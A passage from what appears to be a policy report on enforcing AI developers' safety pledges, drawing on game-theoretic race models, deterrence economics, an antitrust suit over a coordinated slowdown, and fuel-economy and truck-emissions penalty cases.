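Cheating gains a player 1 whatever its partner does, so a reward or punishment must be worth more than 1 to deter it. Players also need a reason to join. Two members who comply each earn 1 minus half the fee, while players who stay out and defect earn 0, so with punishment alone, joining is worthwhile only if the fee is below 2. A larger fine doesn't change this limit, because neither compliant members nor players who stay out pay it. A reward of 2 for compliance raises the limit to 6.

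Reward therefore usually produced more cooperation than punishment, except when both the budget and the fee were small. Spending part of the budget on getting players to join also helped, especially alongside punishment, and the best share to spend this way rose with the fee. If the institution spent too much on joining, it had too little left to enforce compliance, and players who joined and then defected took over.

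The comparison somewhat favors reward, because Han assumes that a reward and a punishment of the same size cost the institution the same amount. Han notes, however, that rewards may become more expensive when most players comply. A fine that everyone avoids costs the institution almost nothing. A government that wanted AI developers to join a demanding pledge might still do well to reward joining, for example with easier access to public contracts, and reserve fines for breaches.

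Cooperation rose slightly when players occasionally made mistakes, staying out when they meant to join or joining when they meant to stay out. Some members cooperate only under an agreement, while others cooperate regardless. If nobody makes mistakes and everyone joins, the two types earn the same, so unconditional cooperators can become common, and players who stay out and defect can then exploit them. When mistakes sometimes prevent an agreement, conditional cooperators protect themselves and earn more, which keeps unconditional cooperators rare. In Han's analysis, complying with the agreement was stable against every other strategy only when players sometimes made such mistakes.

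Players' mistakes in carrying out the agreement (defecting when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse) made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring for firms that fear an occasional accidental breach, but less relevant to a firm that will quite likely be unable to keep its promise.

### How people behave in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked 338 people to play a version of the race in pairs, without pledges. Unsafe work was again 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and the payoffs in each round matched those of the pledge model. The winner got a prize of 100. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Players who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or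 90%.

In the theoretical analysis, players should start unsafely when the maximum risk is 60% but safely when it is 90%. Participants in the experiment worked unsafely about equally often at both levels. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level in the race and had just worked safely, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The pledge depends on the idea that developers answer unsafe work with unsafe work, and the patterns do fit that idea.

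The experiment fits the assumption about imitation less well. The theory matched people's behaviour best when β was 0.01, a hundredth of the usual value in the pledge model. At that setting, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 more only 62% of the time. Developers who learned so little from one another's results would not divide cleanly into pledgers and open risk-takers. Companies may pay more attention to money than volunteers in an online experiment do, but they have far fewer races to learn from.

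A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had frontier language models play the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. It also extended the rules to more than two companies. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and liability among the next things to test, so the central claim about pledges still rests on theory.

Imitation is an even greater problem where disasters are rare. In the model, developers copy strategies according to their average earnings, which include the losses from disasters. A real company sees only one outcome for each rival. If unsafe work carries a 10% risk of disaster, nine in ten companies that try it will appear to have succeeded. Han and colleagues say an advantage of pledges is that regulators need not estimate the risk of a new technology in advance. But developers then have to judge the risk themselves,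 and those ahead in the race have a reason to judge it low.

### When pledgers try and fail

In the race model, every firm that breaks its pledge meant to cheat from the start. This report is mainly concerned with firms that may pledge sincerely and then find that they can't meet the standard. An institution that sees only the unsafe result will punish both kinds of firm.

Suppose one developer has a 50% chance of meeting the promised standard and its rival is certain to meet it. If a pledger falls short, the institution cuts its speed by 1. The weaker developer works at the safe speed of 1 whether or not it meets the standard, so the penalty reduces its speed to zero. Counting only the prize, it earns 50 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, or 25 on average. If it doesn't pledge, both developers work unsafely and each earns 75 × (1 − p_r). It will therefore pledge only if the risk,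 p_r, is above 0.67, instead of 0.33.

The stronger developer, by contrast, gets the whole prize whenever its rival fails, so it averages 75 and would welcome the pledge whatever the level of risk. A leading company therefore has a commercial reason to propose standards that its competitors will struggle to meet. If the weaker company refuses the pledge, both go back to working unsafely, including the one that could have met the standard.

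If both developers have a 50% chance of meeting the commitment, each sometimes gains from the other's failure. Each earns 37.5 on average, and both will pledge if the risk is above 0.5. Uncertainty about what is achievable is therefore most harmful when the developers are unequal.

According to Han, one advantage of voluntary agreements is that players who lack the resources to cooperate can stay out. This helps a firm that knows before signing that it lacks the resources, but one that finds out afterwards gets the same penalty as a firm that cheats. Competitors that copy successful strategies will learn from its example not to sign.

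### When the risk falls on everyone

In the race model, an unsafe developer that has a disaster loses its own earnings, and no one else is harmed. So when Han and colleagues call risk-taking at low p_r beneficial, they are adding up only the developers' payoffs. But an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would mostly harm people outside the race.

The first boundary is easy to adjust. Suppose a disaster also costs the public k times the value of the prize. Counting that loss, safe work is better for society when

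p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k).

If s is 1.5 and k is 9, the boundary falls from 33% to about 3.3%. Developers don't bear the extra loss, so they still decline to pledge at any risk below 33%. Between 3.3% and 33%, they openly take risks that are bad for society, and they aren't penalised because they made no pledge. Penalising every unsafe developer, which looked like over-regulation in this range, would now be the better policy.

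This is the most serious limit on applying the model to catastrophic risks. Letting developers opt out works well when they bear the consequences of the risks they take, so it suits a promise about the reliability of a company's product much better than a promise about preventing the theft of dangerous models.

Developers have more reason for restraint if a disaster would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that gap widens.

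Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level keep in step with safety research. Firms that start level with safety research earn more by pacing together if the hazard of racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up. For example, suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research advances at half of full speed. Pacing firms then give up 5 percentage points of growth, so they earn more than they would by racing if racing carries an effective hazard of more than 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study outcomes in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Among these, though, racing is the only stable one when the hazard is low enough. When the hazard is high enough, pacing is stable and racing isn't, and in between either can be stable.

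Some restraint is therefore possible without any pledge or penalty. A pledge could be most useful in the middle range, where two firms might race only because each expects the other to. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so they will still accept more risk than the public would want. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies normally have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell.

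### When rivals agree to slow down

In the race model, competitors agree to work more slowly and then slow down anyone who breaks the agreement. Agreements between rivals to restrict what they offer are generally suspect under competition law, and a version of this problem has already come before an American court.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to cooperate in slowing development for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say the companies illegally agreed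 to coordinate a slowdown that would make the subscriptions less valuable.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs regard that pressure as how competition should work, whereas in the race model it drives developers into unsafe work when all of them would do better by working safely.

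These are only allegations, and executives who endorse an essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But the pledge in the model would be much easier to challenge legally, because its terms are explicit, it takes effect only if both rivals sign, and it slows their product development. Punishment by a partner adds to the legal risk. Companies can't slow a rival directly, so they would have to do something like jointly refuse to share research or computing power with it, which could look like a boycott.

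Even if an institution took over the punishment, the developers would still have an agreement with each other, which raises an antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged this in the essay and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. The plaintiffs say they don't oppose companies asking for an exemption or for regulation, but Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. An antitrust exemption would be in line with Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's recommendation for polluting industries.

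Developers can avoid an agreement by making separate promises that depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic has made such a promise, to try to match competitors' better safeguards. The plaintiffs' own distinction would seem to allow this, since each company decides for itself. But no partner or institution has agreed to punish Anthropic if it fails to match those safeguards, so its promise lacks the part of the model that stops false pledgers.

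## How large a penalty must be, and how likely its detection

In the race model, enforcers catch every false pledger they meet. Real regulators miss many breaches, so a firm considering breaking a promise weighs a fairly certain gain against a penalty it may never face.

Economists usually start from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that offenders choose as other people do, and commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. Let G be the gain from a breach, F the fine, and d the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach. The offender expects

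d × U(G − F) + (1 − d) × U(G),

where U is the value the offender puts on a sum of money. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this comes to G − dF. The fine therefore deters the breach when

dF ≥ G.

This is the rule from the earlier model, with the expected penalty x written as dF, the probability of detection times the fine. In that model, G was only the money saved by not complying, but for an AI developer it also includes what the company earns by releasing a model sooner. A regulator that catches one breach in ten needs a fine ten times the gain.

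Becker showed that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, as judges often say, only for offenders who like risk. If an offender dislikes risk, a 10% rise in the fine deters more than a 10% rise in the chance of conviction. A developer that is losing a race may well behave as if it likes risk, as players who had fallen behind in the race experiment tended to do. Raising the chance of detection would then deter it more than the same percentage rise in the fine.

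### A capped fine against a few days' head start

California's SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million. Suppose a developer facing the same cap has promised to run a safety test before release, and would gain $500,000 for each day it releases earlier.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Expected penalty | Longest delay the fine outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 2 days |
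| 50% | $500,000 | 1 day |
| 25% | $250,000 | 12 hours |
| 10% | $100,000 | Just under 5 hours |

If the test takes six weeks, skipping it is worth $21 million. The fine would have to be at least $21 million if the regulator always noticed, and $210 million if it noticed one time in ten.

How a law counts violations can matter as much as the cap on fines. If each day on the market without the test were a separate violation, six weeks would expose the developer to $42 million, which is enough to deter it if the chance of punishment is at least 50%. The cap also affects firms very differently. A small developer that gains only $5,000 a day would have to save 200 days to cover a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed.

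### What limits a larger fine

Becker's reasoning seems to favour very large fines and very few inspectors, because catching offenders uses up public money, whereas a fine only transfers it. If firms care only about the average penalty, a government can halve the probability of detection, d, double the fine, F, and deter equally well while spending less on enforcement. By the same reasoning, it could repeat this step indefinitely.

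A firm can't pay more than it has, which limits how much a larger penalty can deter it. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may spend too little on making it safe, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

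The size of this problem depends on the legal rule. Suppose an accident would cause harm of 1,000, and precautions costing 10 would cut its probability from 10% to 2%. The precautions prevent 80 of expected harm, so they are worth taking. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Precautions reduce its chance of losing everything by 8 percentage points, so the firm will take them only if its assets exceed 125. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Precautions remove its entire 10% risk of having to pay, so it will take them if its assets exceed 100.

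A penalty for breaking a promise is closer to the negligence rule than to strict liability, because a firm that keeps its promise owes nothing. It will therefore deter some firms that are too poor for strict liability to influence, but not the poorest. If a start-up has $50 million and would gain $10 million from a breach, raising the fine above $50 million adds no deterrence because the start-up can't pay more, so the regulator has to catch at least one breach in five.

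Such firms also have little reason to insure themselves. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would not otherwise bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that these requirements may shut out some firms that should be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance can also make firms less careful if insurers can't observe how careful they are. Insurers would probably find it as hard as regulators do to judge the quality of a developer's safety tests.

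Mistakes are another limit. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because staying innocent then protects them less. If a regulator punishes a share d of breaches but also wrongly punishes a share e of firms that complied, the condition becomes

(d − e)F ≥ G.

If a firm that breaks its promise has a 30% chance of being fined, and a firm that keeps it has a 10% chance of being fined by mistake, a fine of 100 deters breaches worth up to 20, because breaking the promise raises the expected fine from 10 to 30. Doubling the fine would deter breaches worth up to 40, but it would also double the expected loss for firms that keep their promises, which gives honest firms a reason not to promise.

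Mistakes are more likely when a promise is vague. Stigler wrote that promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis" are difficult or impossible to enforce, so people either leave them out of contracts or enforce them only after a flagrant breach. A promise to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low has much the same problem. A more specific promise, such as one to publish a test report by 1 March, could carry a heavy fine with little danger of error.

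Finally, a serious breach must carry a larger penalty than a minor one. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, a regulator that fines a developer the maximum for a late report has no larger fine to deter it from releasing a dangerous model.

The same goes for concealment. Suppose a developer has skipped a test and will pay 10 if it admits this. If it hides the lapse, the regulator will find out 25% of the time. If the fine for a hidden lapse is also 10, hiding it costs 2.5 on average. That fine must be above 40 for admitting the lapse to cost less than hiding it.

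### Caps, shares of revenue and removal of the gain

The law could cap a fine at a fixed amount, set it as a share of the firm's revenue, or set it at whatever the firm gained from the breach. The table compares these methods for two imaginary developers that each skip a six-week test, with a 25% chance of punishment. The small developer has annual revenue of $20 million and gains $210,000, while the large one has revenue of $10 billion and gains $21 million.

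| Penalty | Expected cost to the small developer | Expected cost to the large developer | Whom it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $1 million | $250,000 | $250,000 | The small one |
| 1% of annual revenue | $50,000 | $25 million | The large one |
| Removal of the gain | $52,500 | $5.25 million | Neither |
| Five times the gain | $262,500 | $26.25 million | Both |

Taking away a firm's gain from a breach is enough to make the breach unprofitable only if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is 25%, the firm keeps its profit three times out of four, so the regulator would have to take the gain and add a fine of at least three times that amount.

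A penalty set as a multiple of the gain fits both developers, but the gain can be hard to measure. If a six-week lead won the developer a large customer for ten years, or persuaded investors to fund the next model, a court could take longer to settle the lead's value than the model stays in use. A share of revenue is cruder, but anyone can calculate it from the accounts. However, revenue may have little to do with the breach. A laboratory funded by investors and without any sales would owe nothing, even if its model was very dangerous.

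Lawmakers could also base the penalty on the harm from a breach instead of the developer's gain. If the expected penalty equals the expected harm, a developer will break its promise only when it gains more than others lose, which was the best result in the small model. This approach would suit breaches with modest, measurable consequences. The harm from a catastrophe would exceed any developer's assets, so no developer could pay a penalty that large, and Shavell's problem would arise again.

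### Sanctions other than fines

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists the form of the sanction among the basic questions of the field, beginning with the choice between a fine and a prison term. Becker argued that fines cost society the least, because others receive what the offender pays. Prison hurts the offender and also costs taxpayers money for guards and buildings. Most other sanctions also impose some cost on people besides the offender, which affects whether a firm will believe the threat.

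A government agency that penalizes a developer by cancelling its contract also loses the product. The threat to cancel is credible if the agency can switch to another developer within weeks, but much less so if its staff have built their work around one company's models. It would not deter a developer that sells only to consumers.

The advantage of a compulsory delay is that nobody has to work out how much a day's lead is worth. If a developer released its model six weeks early and the regulator catches a quarter of such breaches, holding back its next model for 24 weeks cancels the expected gain, provided a day's lead is worth about the same for both models. A delay also deters a company with few assets. But the regulator needs the legal power to stop a release and must be willing to inconvenience customers who did nothing wrong. The threat is strongest before the model is released, because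 a regulator cannot recall weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

A firm's reputation can suffer without a regulator's involvement, but only if people learn of the failure. In the study of climate targets, the press covered only 3.4% of the failures, and the shares of two firms it named fell about 5% further than expected, on average. If those figures held generally, the expected loss from missing a target would be about 0.17% of a firm's value. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $17 million, far more than a $1 million fine. This rough calculation rests on two firms, but it suggests that a small chance of bad publicity could matter more to a large developer than a capped fine. Bad publicity would matter most where customers and staff understand the breach and can easily move to a rival.

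### Fuel economy: certain detection and a small fine

American fuel-economy rules show what happens when detection is nearly certain and the fine is low. Manufacturers face the same choice between complying and paying as firms whose voluntary commitments carry a penalty, although the rules are legal obligations and so aren't evidence about why firms make promises. Under a 1975 law, the government calculated the average fuel economy of each manufacturer's fleet. A manufacturer that missed the standard owed a fine for every 0.1 mile per gallon of shortfall, multiplied by the number of vehicles in the fleet.

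The penalty was $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard for years, until the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised it to $14 in 2016. A fleet that missed by 2 miles per gallon would have cost its maker $110 per vehicle at the old rate and $280 at the new one. According to *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025), a page from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, some manufacturers chose to pay because their less efficient vehicles were so profitable. Just Auto reported that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for the 2019 and 2020 model years, after about $400 million in earlier fines.

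The increase took years to settle. Manufacturers' trade groups petitioned against it, the first Trump administration tried to delay and then cancel it, and a federal court rejected both attempts. NHTSA postponed the higher rate again in January 2021 and restored it in 2022.

On 4 July 2025 Congress set the maximum fine for missing fuel economy standards to zero. The standards otherwise stayed in place, according to *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. NHTSA then told manufacturers that they would owe nothing for any year back to model year 2022, though many of those cars were already on the road, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Companies that had missed the 2022 standard escaped payment, and whatever others had spent on meeting it only to avoid the fine was, in hindsight,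 wasted. Schwab (2025), in *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022*, reported that the exact savings were unclear.

The deterrence condition must therefore include the chance that the penalty still exists when the fine is due. A firm deciding today whether to comply will multiply the expected fine, dF, by that chance. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the next government will cancel the fine, the fine must be twice as large to have the same effect.

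NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed on 25 September 2026, lowered the fuel economy standards themselves for model years 2022 to 2031. Ford, General Motors and Stellantis welcomed the change (Associated Press, *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change*, 2026). *GM Could Be The Biggest Winner Of US Emissions Rules Rollback* (O'Neill, 2026) gives the reduction as 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon and General Motors' expected saving as $20.4 billion through 2031.

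That saving seems odd, because the fine for missing the old standard was already zero. General Motors may have intended to comply anyway, perhaps because a later Congress could restore the fine, or the estimate may assume that every company obeys the rules. The zero fine's effect on the cars will be hard to isolate, because manufacturers plan their models years ahead (in 2016 they argued that their plans for 2017 and 2018 were already fixed) and the standards changed less than fifteen months after the fine fell to zero.

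### Raising the chance of detection

A breach of a safety promise inside an AI company may never come to light, and regulators seldom know what share of violations they detect. The Federal Trade Commission could act against an AI company for breaking a published promise. Stigler complained that the agency reported its 1966 work on clothing labels by counting 12,625 inspections and 213 settled cases, which isn't enough to work out what share of the false labels it had found.

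A firm that breaches its commitments repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each breach has a 10% chance of detection, a firm that commits ten has a 65% chance of being caught at least once, by Stigler's formula 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. This helps most if the regulator then looks for the firm's earlier breaches. If it finds and fines all ten whenever it catches one, the expected fine for each rises from 10% of F to 65%, without more routine inspections. The regulator needs reliable records to do this, and audits and whistleblowers can also help.

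There is some evidence that firms are more likely to keep their commitments when they are watched. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, which is a reason to doubt that a commitment will reform a careless company.

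Short and Toffel's other main finding is that facilities were more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits the deterrence condition less neatly. They think some kinds of enforcement can undermine a firm's sense that it ought to comply. Regulators may also threaten the firms they already distrust, and know things about them that past records don't show. Either way, the finding doesn't contradict the case for a background threat of regulation, since the threat of a law covering a whole industry is different from a warning to one factory. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

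### Accepting a new promise in place of a fine

A regulator that catches a firm may settle for a promise to behave better. European competition law has allowed this since a reform in 2003. A firm under investigation can offer to change its conduct, and if the European Commission accepts the offer, the changes become binding and the case closes without a fine or a finding of wrongdoing. *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments* (Polo and Rey, 2022) cites a count in which 27 of the Commission's 47 decisions on abuse of a dominant position between 2004 and 2013 were of this kind.

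In one model, a firm knows whether a profitable practice is harmful, but the authority doesn't. The authority can investigate, which costs both sides money and uncovers a harmful practice only some of the time. Suppose a harmful practice earns the firm 100 and does 200 of harm. An investigation costs each side 10 and has a 50% chance of proving the harm. If the harm is proved, the firm loses its profit and pays a fine of 60. A firm with a harmful practice therefore expects to lose 10 + 0.5 × 160 = 90 if it is investigated, so it has little reason to start the practice.

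If the firm can offer to scale the practice back, an authority that knows the practice is harmful will accept a cut of 40%. The cut leaves 120 of harm, and an investigation would be no better, since it would leave 100 on average and cost 20. The firm can then expect to keep 60 from the practice instead of 10, because it loses 40 rather than 90, so more firms will try it.

The authority also investigates less when it can accept promises. It can't investigate every firm that makes no offer, because then every harmful firm would make one, leaving only harmless firms that aren't worth investigating. With these numbers, it investigates about 44% of the firms that make no offer. If it couldn't accept promises, it would investigate every firm when the practice is very likely to be harmful. Polo and Rey proved that in such cases, being able to accept promises leaves society worse off whenever harmful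 firms sometimes reveal themselves by making an offer.

The result is less clear when the practice is more likely to be harmless. Firms may then make the same small offer whether or not their practice is harmful, and the authority accepts it without learning which practices are harmful. The arrangement can therefore benefit society only if it deters enough firms from starting the practice.

An AI regulator would face the same temptation. If a developer has released a model without a promised test, the regulator can quickly obtain a promise to test the next one and avoid a lawsuit, but the developer keeps what it gained from the early release. Accepting such promises may be sensible in each case but still be a bad policy. Choné and colleagues (2014), whose work Polo and Rey discuss, found that an authority may want to announce in advance when it will refuse such offers, but that firms may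 not believe the announcement, because once a case is open the authority has good reason to accept.

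## Penalties when the promised standard may be out of reach

A penalty deters a breach by making it cost more than compliance, which works only if the firm can comply. When the firm couldn't have complied, a regulator or court still has to decide what to do with it, and that decision affects what other firms promise and how hard they try to keep their promises.

### Three rules for a failed promise

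Under strict liability, a firm pays a penalty whenever it fails to meet its promise, whatever the cause. This gives it a reason to find out what it can achieve before it promises. After that, it benefits from anything that makes success more likely, including research that no outsider would think to demand. The rule is easy to administer because nobody has to establish why the firm failed. But it also makes ambitious promises risky, so a cautious firm may promise something easier or nothing at all.

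A reasonable-effort rule punishes a firm only if it did less than it should have, so a firm that is willing to try can safely promise something difficult. Once it has made the promise, however, it gains most from effort that a judge can see. A developer might commission many security audits because they leave a record, and neglect a redesign of its systems that would help more but is harder to explain in court.

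A third possibility is to punish every failure unless the firm proves that compliance was impossible. This is stricter than the reasonable-effort rule, because a firm has no excuse if a safeguard was available, even at a ruinous price. It encourages ambitious promises, but it also encourages impossible ones, because a firm that already knows it can't meet a standard could promise to meet it, enjoy the publicity and later prove that compliance was impossible. A firm that knew this and didn't tell its readers should therefore not be allowed to use the excuse.

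### The model when compliance may be impossible

In the small model used earlier, a firm gains R = 30 by publishing, then learns its cost of complying, C (anything from 0 to 100), and either complies or faces an expected penalty of x. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the firm cannot comply at all, which it discovers only after publishing.

If the regulator punishes every failure, the firm always bears x in the impossible cases. In the others, the promise costs x − x²/200 on average, as before. The overall average is

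0.8(x − x²/200) + 0.2x = x − 0.004x².

The firm publishes if this is at most 30. Setting it equal to 30 gives the highest penalty the firm will accept:

x = (1 − √(1 − 0.48))/0.008 ≈ 34.9.

The firm complies if compliance is possible and costs less than 34.9, which happens 0.8 × 34.9% ≈ 28% of the time.

If the regulator excuses proven impossibility, the firm bears nothing in those cases. The condition becomes

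0.8(x − x²/200) = 30, or x − x²/200 = 37.5,

and the highest acceptable penalty is x = 100 − √(10,000 − 7,500) = 50. The firm now complies 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the time.

Excusing the firm from the penalty when it cannot meet the standard does not reduce compliance, because the firm would have failed in those cases anyway. It also saves the firm money, so the regulator can set a higher penalty for the cases where a penalty can affect compliance.

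A reasonable-effort rule does better still if the judge knows what compliance would have cost. Suppose the judge imposes a penalty larger than k for a failure, but only if the safeguard would have cost k or less. The firm then complies whenever C is at most k, and never pays a penalty. Its average cost is 0.8 × (k/100) × (k/2) = 0.004k², which reaches 30 when k is about 86.6, and this raises compliance to 69%.

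| Rule | What the judge must find out | Most the firm will accept | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish every failure | Whether the firm failed | A penalty of 34.9 | 28% |
| Excuse proven impossibility | Also whether it could have complied | A penalty of 50 | 40% |
| Punish only a lack of reasonable effort | Also what compliance would have cost | Required spending of up to 86.6 | 69% |
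| Excuse any firm that says it was unable | Only what the firm says | Any penalty | 0% |

The gains depend on what the judge can find out. They also assume that R stays at 30 under every rule, although readers may value a promise less if failure to keep it can be excused. Excusing proven impossibility would still beat punishing every failure unless it reduced R below about 23.

### Why the firm's word is not enough

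In the last row of the table, the firm claims impossibility whatever its costs turn out to be, because the claim is free and complying isn't. It publishes, collects its 30 and never complies. Raising the fine doesn't help because the firm never pays it.

An imperfect check is still useful. Suppose an examiner judges firms' claims that they could not comply, and is right 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. The highest penalty the firm will accept is then about 56. At that penalty, a firm that could have complied expects to lose about 45 if it makes a false claim, while an honest one expects to lose about 11. The firm complies 36% of the time, and this achieves about two-thirds of the improvement that a perfect examiner would bring. If the examiner does no better than a coin toss, compliance falls to 28%, the same as punishing everyone.

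Even with a perfect examiner, excusing impossibility can discourage a firm from making compliance possible. At a penalty of 50, the promise costs the firm 37.5 on average when compliance is possible and nothing when it is impossible, so the firm loses money if its engineers discover how to build the missing safeguard. Under strict liability, it would gain from the discovery, but only by about 6. An excuse for impossibility therefore needs to require that the firm keep trying, or impose a cost that grows the longer it fails.

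### Paying to sell an engine that misses the standard

American law lets a maker of heavy-duty engines, such as those in trucks, pay a "nonconformance penalty" if it misses an emissions standard and still get the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certificate it needs to sell them. The scheme comes from a 1977 amendment, set out in U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. In the 1970s Congress wanted standards strict enough to force the industry to invent new technology, but worried that a manufacturer that fell behind would have to leave the market. These standards are legal obligations, so the scheme isn't evidence of why firms make promises, but it is an example of a regulator trying to distinguish firms that are unable to comply from those that are unwilling.

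Before offering the option, the EPA must find that a standard has become harder to meet, that meeting it takes substantial work, and that some manufacturer, which the agency calls a technological laggard, is likely to fail for technological reasons. EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) argues that this relief makes stricter standards possible, because the agency might otherwise have to set standards that the slowest firm was sure to meet. The excuse in the model similarly lets the regulator raise the penalty from 34.9 to 50.

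The law requires the charge to reflect how far the engine exceeds the standard, to rise over time, and to "remove any competitive disadvantage" for manufacturers that complied. The EPA therefore bases the charge on what a manufacturer saves by missing the standard. It first sets an upper limit on emissions, above which an engine cannot be certified even if the manufacturer pays. It then estimates how much more it costs to build and run an engine that meets the standard than one at the upper limit. It uses a near-worst-case estimate so that the charge also protects rivals with high compliance costs.

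In 2012 the standard for the largest truck engines was 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per unit of work, and the upper limit was 0.50. The EPA estimated these differences for one engine over its lifetime:

| Item | Extra cost of a compliant engine |
|---|---|
| Fuel | $8,833 |
| Diesel exhaust fluid, used to clean the exhaust | −$6,191 |
| Hardware | $927 |
| Research and development | $19 |
| Warranty and other manufacturer costs | $135 |
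| Owner's repairs | $52 |
| **Charge at the upper limit** | **$3,775** |

The penalty for an engine emitting 0.30 grams, a third of the way from the standard to the limit, was a third of this, or $1,259. Most of the penalty reflects savings that go to the truck's owner. These savings belong in the calculation because a buyer who expects lower running costs will pay more for the dirtier engine.

In its first year, the charge is meant only to cancel the advantage a manufacturer gains by missing the standard. If it stayed at that level, a manufacturer could keep paying indefinitely and be no worse off than a rival that had met the standard. The charge therefore rises each year to preserve the incentive to comply, which excusing manufacturers for free would remove. The EPA expected the 2012 maximum to increase by several hundred dollars a year and possibly pass $5,000 by 2015, by which time a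 manufacturer would have to comply or lose its market.

The charge also reduces the need for proof, because a firm that falsely claims it can't meet the standard has to pay roughly what it saved. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Nonconformance Penalties for Gasoline-Fueled and Diesel Heavy-Duty Engines and Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, let the EPA presume that a failure is technological when it isn't sure. If firms were excused without paying, this presumption would come close to taking their word. The charge makes it much safer, provided the EPA sets the right amount.

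### Mack Trucks v. EPA

In 2001 the EPA ordered a 95% cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy-duty engines by 2010, although no technology could then achieve it. Most manufacturers invested hundreds of millions of dollars in selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust with a chemical agent, and met the standard. Navistar instead tried recirculating exhaust gas through the engine and did not meet the standard. It kept selling engines by using saved emission credits, but told the EPA in October 2011 that these would run out during 2012.

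On 31 January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. The agency skipped the usual step of publishing a proposal and inviting comments. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said that the normal process takes six to nine months and that waiting for it would have forced Navistar to temporarily stop making its large diesel engines. She also said, "It's not EPA's job to punish Navistar," according to Transport Topics' *EPA Says It Took Shortcut In Navistar Penalty Rule*.

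Navistar's competitors, including Mack and Volvo, had sued, and on 12 June the appeals court struck down the interim rule. Judge Brown (2012), in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that the only emergency was the threat to Navistar's finances, and that any manufacturer whose product missed a standard could make the same complaint. The court ruled only on the missing procedure, but it added that the charge was meant for manufacturers that had "made every effort to comply", not for those that chose not to adopt a working technology. It was also "highly skeptical" that the interim terms protected the firms that had complied.

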